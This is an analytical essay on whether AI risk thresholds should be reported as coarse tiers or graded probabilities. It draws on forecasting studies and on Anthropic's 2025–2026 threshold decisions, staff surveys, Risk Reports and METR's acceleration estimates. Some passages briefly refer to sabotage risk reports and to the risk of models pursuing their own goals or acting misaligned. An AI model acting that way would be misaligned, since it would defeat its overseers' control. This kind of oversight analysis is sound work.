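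None of these defences requires discarding the estimate. Dreyfuss and Hoong had every applicant's full risk score, which they needed to sort applicants at the right cutoff and to test other cutoffs. A developer can likewise give a hurried executive a tier and keep the estimate for whoever sets next year's boundary. A regulator with four times as much at stake would also need the estimate, or at least a tier with a different boundary.

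## How much accuracy do forecasts lose when rounded into a few bins?

The safeguard example used invented probabilities and treated them as correct. Real estimates contain errors, and if the errors are large, most of the detail that a tier removes could be noise. Researchers can check this using forecasts of world politics. They can round people's probabilities into a few bins, compare both versions with what happened, and measure how much accuracy the rounded version loses.

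Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US intelligence research agency's tournaments from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a set date. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to teams and gave some an hour of training in forecasting. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters", and as a group they generally stayed ahead in later years.

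### The Brier score

The study measures accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria by the end of 2018. Assad stayed in power, so the forecast scores (0 − 0.6)², or 0.36. If he had lost power, it would have scored (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

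A single score mixes skill with luck, but the average over many forecasts can be split into meaningful parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability pₖ into a group. Let wₖ be the group's share of all forecasts, qₖ the fraction of its events that happened, and ȳ the fraction of all events that happened. Then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

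The first term, reliability, grows when events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen much more or much less often than that. The second, resolution, improves the score when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The third depends only on the questions.

Rounding affects the first two terms in different ways. Suppose half of a forecaster's estimates are 5%, half are 25%, and events happen at those rates. If she replaces them all with 15%, she is still right on average, but she no longer separates the two groups, and her score worsens from 0.1175 to 0.1275. An overconfident forecaster also loses resolution when she rounds, but her score may improve overall because the midpoint of a wide bin is less extreme than her original estimate.

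### What rounding cost the forecasters

Friedman and colleagues divided the 0–100% scale into equal bins and rounded every forecast to its bin's midpoint. A forecast of 90% becomes 83.3% with three bins and 75% with two. They chose the numbers of bins to match the language of US intelligence reports: two for verbs such as "we judge", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". They also tested the seven unequal bins that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends, which are narrower at the ends of the scale.

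For each question, they compared a group's average score before and after rounding. If the score rose from 0.160 to 0.200, they recorded a 25% loss. The table gives the mean loss across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven official bins | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
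| Untrained individuals | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding into two or three bins made every group's forecasts considerably less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most. The 562% figure needs careful interpretation, however, because a small absolute loss can be a large percentage of a score near zero. A superforecaster who gives 2% to an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. Rounding into two bins changes the 2% to 25%, which scores 0.0625. That score is 156 times as high, but the absolute increase is 0.062, about a quarter of the difference between a perfect score and the score from always answering 50%. A few questions like this can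 raise the mean loss a lot, which is why the median loss is much smaller.

Rounding forecasts into seven bins reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by only 0.7% to 1.9%, depending on where the boundaries lie, and the 1.9% loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This result supports using coarse categories, but not systems with only two or three levels. It suggests that such systems could recover most of the lost accuracy by adding a few more levels.

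The accuracy loss also depends on where the bin boundaries fall, as in the safeguard example. Superforecasters lost an average of 6.1% with the official seven-bin scale and 40.4% with seven equal bins. They often gave estimates near 0% or 100%, where the official bins are narrow.

Rounding can improve ordinary forecasters' extreme estimates. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at estimates below about 14% or above about 86%, rounding to seven equal bins improved the median Brier score for forecasters as a whole by 0.5%, although it worsened the mean by 3.4%. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the median by 7.5% and the mean by 1.1%. Many people who said 2% or 99% would have done better with a less extreme estimate. But rounding superforecasters' extreme estimates worsened their median Brier score by 32.2%.

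The study has several limits. Participants gave numerical forecasts that the researchers rounded afterwards, so the losses show how much information rounding removed, not how well the same people would have done if they had thought in categories from the start. The participants were volunteers, 83% of them men, and nearly two-thirds had a bachelor's degree. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the organisers used only questions that a judge could later settle. Friedman and colleagues found similar results at shorter and longer horizons within the tournament but had no data on forecasts several years ahead.

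Rounding to a midpoint also assumes that readers know exactly what range a category covers. Friedman and colleagues describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro in the Bay of Pigs invasion at about 30%, then wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave numbers from 2 to 50 for "possible" and from 28 to 90 for "very likely". With disagreement this wide, verbal categories probably lose more in use than the table suggests. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 online participants agreed significantly better about what an intelligence assessment meant when they saw numerical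 ranges, with or without the words.

### How fine a scale can people use?

For each question, Friedman and colleagues also found the smallest number of bins at which rounding caused no detectable loss in the median score. This number averaged 6.1 and was above seven for 42% of questions. They then did the same for each forecaster. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins. In the simplest of the study's statistical models, the estimate for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster was only about 3.6 bins.

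Rounding to 3.6 bins may lose accuracy that went undetected, so that figure does not show that three or four tiers can hold everything an ordinary assessor knows. People who answered more questions had higher thresholds, but Friedman and colleagues could not say how much of this came from practice and how much from having more data in which to find a small loss. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* argues that too little data is the better explanation. It says that although nobody can reliably tell a 42% event from a 43% one, the second kind may still happen slightly more often, and rounding discards that difference. Rounding would do no harm only if people had a few fixed levels of belief, with only random jitter between them. It seems more likely that they have a rough sense of the probability and make errors around it, in which case their best guess is still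 the best number to use.

The essay recommends giving the exact number together with its resilience, meaning how far it would probably move after more work. For example, "12%, but I would expect to move by six points if I spent another five hours on it" gives both, while "roughly 10%" makes the estimate less precise without showing how uncertain it is.

Precision can also be measured without bins. In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, niplav (2023) notes that rounding can improve a forecast by accident, for instance by moving 75% up to 80% for an event that then happens, so scores in small datasets fluctuate as the bins widen. niplav instead proposes adding random noise to the forecasts and measuring how much it takes to make the score noticeably worse, since a little noise is enough to do this when forecasts are precise.

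niplav adds the noise to the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On that scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 9%. On the ordinary scale the first step is less than one percentage point, and equal bins ignore it altogether. Using this method on four sets of forecasts, including two from the Good Judgment Project, niplav found that it took noise with a width of about 1.2 to 1.5 units to do noticeable damage. The four results are useful mainly for comparison, because "noticeable" meant a drop of 0.01 in the average logarithmic score, and niplav concedes that a cutoff like this is probably arbitrary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *precision of sets of forecasts*, objected that the verdict on rounding might change with a different scoring rule and doubted that precision is a single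 constant at all.

Researchers can also estimate directly how much of a difference in accuracy comes from information and how much from noise. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does this for language models trained to forecast under several scoring rules. The model rewarded with the Brier score gained the most information, while the one rewarded with a logarithmic score had the least noise, and the paper notes that similar overall scores can hide such differences. The distinction matters when choosing a scale. If two assessors have the same Brier score, the one with more information and more noise may benefit from better averaging, whereas bins would only remove some of what she knows.

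### Do numbers make people overconfident?

Officials often refuse to give numerical probabilities because they fear that numbers will look more scientific than they are. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 407 national security officials in two military education programmes and 3,017 people recruited online.

In one experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to aid local forces, with the risks given either in words ("likely") or in numbers ("65 percent"). Numbers did not make participants keener to act or less interested in waiting for more information, as would be expected if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Among the online participants, numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. In the larger of two samples of officials, the drop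 was only 0.10 points and could easily have been chance. In the smaller sample, where 199 officials each read a single hostage scenario, support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and willingness to delay was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The experiment cannot show whether the extra caution led to better decisions.

In the other experiment, participants made the estimates themselves, and those who used numbers were somewhat less accurate. Participants answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, either in percentages or by choosing one of seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the gap among online participants was 11%. The officials who used percentages gave more extreme answers, on average 26 percentage points away from 50% compared with 19 for those who used phrases, and this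 accounted for the gap.

To compare the groups fairly, the researchers put everyone's answers into the same seven categories before scoring them, so officials who wrote 83% got no credit for the extra precision. The 14% therefore measures how having to think in percentages affects people's judgment, whereas the tournament study measures how much information the percentages hold. Both effects can be real, and a developer that asked its staff for probabilities would face both.

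The harm came mostly from the weakest participants. Excluding the worst quarter reduced the gap among officials to 5%, and there was no significant difference in the better half of each sample. Allowing for other readings of the phrases also reduced the gap among officials, to 6% or 8%. Friedman and colleagues suspected that professional analysts with training and good incentives would suffer less, and concluded that the results favoured numbers on balance.

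A much larger, later study gives less reason to trust professionals' intuitions. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% every time. When they used words instead of numbers, the statements they called "almost certain" were still false 32% of the time.

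For assessors like these, coarse categories would improve accuracy. The statements that the officials rated at 90% have an expected score of (0.90 − 0.57)² + 0.57 × 0.43, or 0.354. A two-bin scale turns 90% into 75% and lowers the score to 0.278. Relabelling 90% as 57% lowers it further, to 0.245, and keeps these statements separate from those rated 60% or 80%. Rounding is a crude way to correct overconfidence when a record exists, but it also works without one.

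Training may be better than either. Friedman had a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored better on average than officials who had not read it (0.274 compared with 0.291), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. They still did worse than someone who always says 50%. These were quick survey answers, and real analysis usually takes longer and involves more people. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

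Words may also be useful in a way that accuracy scores don't measure. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A label that communicates a recommendation well may suit staff who choose safeguards, but it would be little help to a regulator who wanted to know how large the risk was.

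### How far does this apply to AI risk?

The accuracy loss of about 12% in the three-bin column does not apply to OpenAI's three tiers in each domain, because those tiers describe abilities and have no midpoints to score. To repeat the tournament study for capability tiers, researchers would need a long record of models, their test results, their tiers and the harm that followed. They could then check whether the test results predicted harm better than the tiers did. Too few severe harms have occurred to build such a record.

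The evidence applies better to judging whether a model has reached a threshold. Staff can be 5%, 40% or 95% sure that it has, and a yes-or-no finding reduces this to two bins, the scale that lost the most accuracy in the tournament. The match is still loose, because the study split the scale at 50%, while a developer that treats "cannot rule out" as "crossed" puts the boundary far lower, which may be sensible given what is at stake. But more evidence sometimes settles or nearly settles these judgments, as it did within a month for Astra's cyber capabilities, so a developer that recorded its probability at each stage could eventually score its own accuracy.

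Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to score because catastrophes are rare. If all 380 of the tournament's questions had been about equally unlikely events, and none had happened, the results would have ruled out probabilities above about 0.8% at the 5% significance level. Ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions. The tournament therefore gives no direct evidence that anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000. Participants also answered exactly 0% or 100% in 19% of their forecasts, and the researchers had to change these to 1% and 99% to calculate the logarithmic score.

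Even if there were enough data, the Brier score would be a poor measure of the errors that matter at low probabilities. The lowest of seven equal bins runs from 0 to about 14%, so a forecast of 0.1% is rounded to 7%. If 0.1% was right, the rounding adds (0.07 − 0.001)² to the expected score, which is less than 0.005. Forecasting 57% when the true probability is 50% adds about the same amount. But anyone who multiplies the rounded probability by the size of the harm will overstate the expected harm 70-fold. Rounding into seven bins can therefore make the average forecaster 1.9% less accurate, as in the table, and still make an estimate of catastrophic risk far too high.

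Suppose $10 million buys complete protection against a disaster that would cause a loss of $1 billion. The protection is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above 1%. Someone who is told 7% when the true probability is 0.1% spends $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, and so is $9 million worse off. Someone who is told 0.1% when the true probability is 7% saves $10 million but accepts an expected loss of $70 million, and so is $60 million worse off. The second mistake costs more than six times as much as the first, yet the Brier score penalises them equally.

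Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the insensitivity to the way the Brier score averages losses over imaginary users, whose cutoffs for taking action are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Users who would act on a risk below 1% make up only 1% of that average, but for catastrophic risks they may be the only users who matter. A logarithmic score gives them more weight. It penalizes hearing 7% when the truth is 0.1% about seven times as much as hearing 57% when the truth is 50%, and hearing 0.1% when the truth is 7% about 23 times as much. Flores and colleagues also propose a version of the Brier score that averages only over a plausible range of cutoffs. The ordinary Brier score alone is not enough to measure what is lost by using tiers in AI safety.

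Fine estimates of small risks may still not be worth having. In the lowest bin, the part of the tournament closest to AI catastrophe, rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates improved their scores at the median. Only the superforecasters' small probabilities were clearly more accurate unrounded. The case for asking a developer's staff for graded estimates of catastrophic risk therefore depends heavily on which group they resemble. They have expertise, time and colleagues to argue with. But the project picked its superforecasters by their results on questions that had resolved, and no developer can select people by their record on AI catastrophes. Friedman suggests that officials are overconfident partly because they rarely learn how their judgments turned out, and people who assess extreme risks from AI get even less of this feedback.

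The comparison is also weaker because a developer may need to judge harm that could occur years after it releases a model, while the tournament's forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average. Judging what a model can do today might be easier because it requires no prediction. Friedman and colleagues expected that people could be more precise about the present than about the future. Officials in the 2025 survey were even more overconfident about forecasts than about current facts, which is consistent with that expectation, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

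Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a few percentage points will often make no difference to a decision. They argue for precision because governments make so many decisions that small improvements will sometimes be critical, and nobody can know in advance when. An AI developer decides only a few times a year whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it has fewer chances to benefit from a slightly better estimate. Its case for finer estimates depends less on average accuracy than on whether any of those few decisions is both important and close enough for the lost detail to change it.

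## What happened when Anthropic's models came near its thresholds?

Anthropic has had to make two close decisions about its thresholds. In May 2025 it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. From late 2025 to November 2026 it had to judge how far AI had begun to automate the company's own research. Both times it answered with a tier, though it had more detailed evidence than the tier conveyed.

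### A weapons threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it was using for the first time. For every earlier model, Anthropic had clearly ruled out that the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not clearly rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not found that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. On the same day, it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

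Anthropic published some graded evidence from the start. Its system card for the two models described a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those without a model's help scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Average scores were thus about 1.7 times the unaided level with Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times with Opus 4. The two models ended up on different sides of the threshold, but this trial was one result among many, and no single score determined where the threshold was.

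Anthropic's policy change log (Anthropic, 2026) still includes its October 2024 plan for these safeguards. The plan had four layers against misuse: access rules for vetted users, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the safeguards so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The threshold stayed the same, but "ASL-3" referred to somewhat different safeguards at the end of May than at the beginning.

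Treating "cannot rule out" as "crossed" probably did little harm to Anthropic's own decision, since the same safeguards could well have been best whether the chance that a model had crossed the threshold was 20% or 80%. But outsiders could not tell which figure was closer to Anthropic's view, and the difference would have mattered to anyone trying to predict how soon the next threshold would become relevant.

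The first version of Anthropic's policy included something like a measure of distance, a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model and a threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

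In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another part of its original scheme, a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It wrote in its changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may reach a weapons threshold long before it reaches one for automated research, so it makes little sense to bundle the two into a single "level 4". This is a reason not to group domains together, but it doesn't show whether any one domain has a natural place for a boundary.

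### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

The next threshold, AI R&D-4, was harder to judge. It was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

Anthropic had relied partly on automated tests of research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored near the top of those tests, so they could no longer show that it fell short of the threshold. The company turned to a survey of 18 of the model's heaviest users on its staff. None of them thought that Opus 4.5 could completely replace a junior researcher. They also estimated how much they got done with its help compared with working without it. The median estimate was twice as much and the mean was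 more than three times as much, as quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with 16 people for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Again, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Because of that doubt, it had already promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 the same day as the announcement. So although Anthropic maintained that no model had crossed the threshold,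 people inside the company used the finer evidence and did much of what crossing it would have required.

The survey was weak evidence, however. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Answers also depend on the wording. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) found a median gain of 3 times when it asked about speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times when it asked about the value of their work. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures. A graded answer from a staff survey can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and so can the confidence behind a "no".

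### What goes into a Risk Report

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement. It withdrew Anthropic's promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did, and introduced Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model in public use on a set date, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in the last report.

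For each threat, staff describe how the harm could happen, what the tests and other evidence show, and how well the safeguards work. They then judge the residual risk in absolute terms, say whether a model has crossed any threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If part of their argument is that rival models would create much of the risk anyway, they must also analyse those rivals' capabilities and safeguards. They must report where the company's practice departed from what it described last time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

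Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains far more detail than any tier could hold. It runs to 186 pages, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But it was slow to appear by the standards of the field. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that it described the company as of 15 July, a month before publication, and that a month had become "quite a while".

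Anthropic said the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their main verdicts are short phrases. In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the verdict on misalignment had changed from "very low" to "low". These phrases are also coarse categories, and Anthropic publishes no probability ranges for them. As with the avalanche forecasters' "possible", one reader could take "very low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance, while another could take it to mean 1 in 100,000.

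Readers disagree on whether the verdict on automated research changed between February and August. The blogger wrote that it "stays" at low in August, though with less conviction than before. METR had described the February verdict as "very low". If METR is right, the category changed and a close reader of the reports missed it.

The same review mentions a case where the capability tier could not have helped. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months the residual risk was higher than Anthropic thought, but the models' capability tier and the name of the safeguards stayed the same.

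### METR's May review

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report with access to unpublished material. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but concluded that the report did not adequately support this verdict. METR would probably have rejected the verdict based on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

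One of METR's two criticisms that bear directly on coarsening was that the staff survey's answer options were not granular enough. METR asked for finer options, a larger sample and different framing. If people can say only whether a model could replace a researcher, they will answer "no" whether it can do a tenth of the job or nine-tenths. A company that repeats such a question with each model will see no change in the answers until very late.

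The other was that Anthropic had overlooked in its argument a substantial speed-up in AI research before full automation. This is the same problem at a larger scale. Partly automated research could still bring dangerous capabilities forward by months, and a company that checks only for full automation has no reason to measure partial progress. METR wanted Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which change before the finished models do.

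Anthropic's summary of the survey also wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey was so small that a single answer was a noticeable share of the evidence.

### Three wordings of one threshold

Version 3.0 had already replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold that took account of acceleration. The new threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic said it meant the first.

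The choice mattered a lot, because the median user in the Opus 4.5 survey already claimed to be twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms, and faster researchers directly improve only the algorithms. In the policy's example, doubling means 81-fold growth in a year. Computation would still grow only threefold, so the algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in that year, which normally takes three years.

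Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and AI help does not supply more of those. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. To triple that pace, researchers have to work nine times as fast. Put together, these assumptions give

overall pace = (1 + √L) / 2

where L is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers and the old pace is 1. A twofold speed-up gives an overall pace of about 1.2, and a ninefold one gives 2. Cotra's own estimate is a range of four to nine times at the moment progress doubles. It rises to perhaps ten once the acceleration has lasted some months, because the easy ideas run out sooner.

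Experts disagree widely about this conversion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff said made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that it would take only about a fivefold gain, measured by how much faster each person works. A true fourfold gain was most of the way to the threshold by Redwood's estimate, but a tenth of the way by Anthropic's. A more detailed survey could not have settled which estimate was right, and a yes-or-no verdict concealed how much the result depended on the conversion.

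In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic addressed another ambiguity. Suppose good ideas become so scarce that progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but AI help keeps it where it was. AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress has not sped up. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because progress would most likely continue at the same pace, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of AI systems improving their successors at an ever faster rate. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

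The current wording also gives more detail on both routes to the threshold. Models that could replace Anthropic's research staff count only if they would cost no more than five times as much as the staff. A doubling of the pace of progress counts only if it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and against the pace it would expect without such help.

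The threshold had three wordings in under five months, so a record of yes-or-no verdicts is hard to compare over time. A record of the measured pace would have stayed comparable, because both rewordings concerned which number to compare with the threshold. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences. That would add a few more bins, which is the remedy the forecasting data suggest.

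### Just below two

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The advance looked roughly in line with the existing trend.

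More evidence came that summer, when Anthropic disclosed that its contributors had merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put that figure into several economic models, assuming that the code was as good as before. Each model implied that researchers were more than twice as fast. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

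Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. In it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

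METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that means 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right.

The dispute about the tier itself was much smaller than this gap in wording suggests. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

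### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR published a broader study alongside its review of the August report. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal records on benchmarks, computation and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

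Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' were.

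The threshold at 2 lies well inside all but the last of these ranges. Treating the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution, with ratios spread evenly around 1.9 on a logarithmic scale, gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. This leaves out the uncertainty about method, which is larger. Such an estimate supports preparing for either answer, but gives very little reason to choose between "crossed" and "not crossed".

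METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. That more than meets the policy's causal test, which requires only that automation plausibly played a substantial part. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

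Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. News coverage also left out some of the published detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is a fair headline for the published range of 1.3 to 3 but omits the range itself.

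### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to describe its risks to investors. Zinner followed one paragraph through three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated research. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

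The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole company. But the policy's promises on outside review and delay depend on a model crossing this threshold. If the company has crossed it and its newest model has not, it is unclear whether those promises apply yet.

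It is reasonable to let expectations count, because benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for proof would respond a model generation late. But "expect" doesn't specify a probability or a date. "We expect progress to double" could mean a 55% chance within a year or a 95% chance within three months, and an outside company or a government might respond quite differently to the two. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

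Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the same evidence and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Within one week in November, some well-informed people thought Anthropic had crossed it, others that it had plausibly done so some months before, and others that it was about to, although they were much closer on the underlying number.

### What a graded series would have shown

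Anthropic and METR produced enough estimates for outsiders to assemble a rough series in hindsight. The first two verdicts in the table concern the old AI R&D-4 threshold, and the rest concern its replacement.

| Date | Anthropic's verdict | Speed-up that staff reported | Estimated pace of progress (old pace = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Not crossed | 2 (median) | |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Not crossed, but harder to rule out | 2 (median) | |
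| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Not crossed | 4 | |
| August 2026, Risk Report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | | 1.97 on one private indicator |
| September 2026, Opus 5.5 | Not crossed | | At least 1.5 |
| 5 November 2026, METR's study | "May imminently meet" | About 12, informally | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| 10 November 2026, filing | Met, by expectation | | |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is the source for the September figure, and Cotra is the source for the twelvefold speed-up. For most of this period the verdict column barely changes, while the staff estimates rise sixfold. Cotra's simple model converts speed-ups of 2, 4 and 12 into an overall pace of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2. Applied in April, it would have put the company about halfway to doubling its overall pace. Staff may well have exaggerated, but if they did so about equally each time, the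 direction of change would still have been informative.

The clearest loss of information was in August, when Anthropic did not publish the figure "about 1.97, and plausibly above 2". If it had, the public would have known three months earlier that the company was at its own threshold. METR's review included the figure in November with Anthropic's consent, so it does not seem to have needed to be secret, at least by then.

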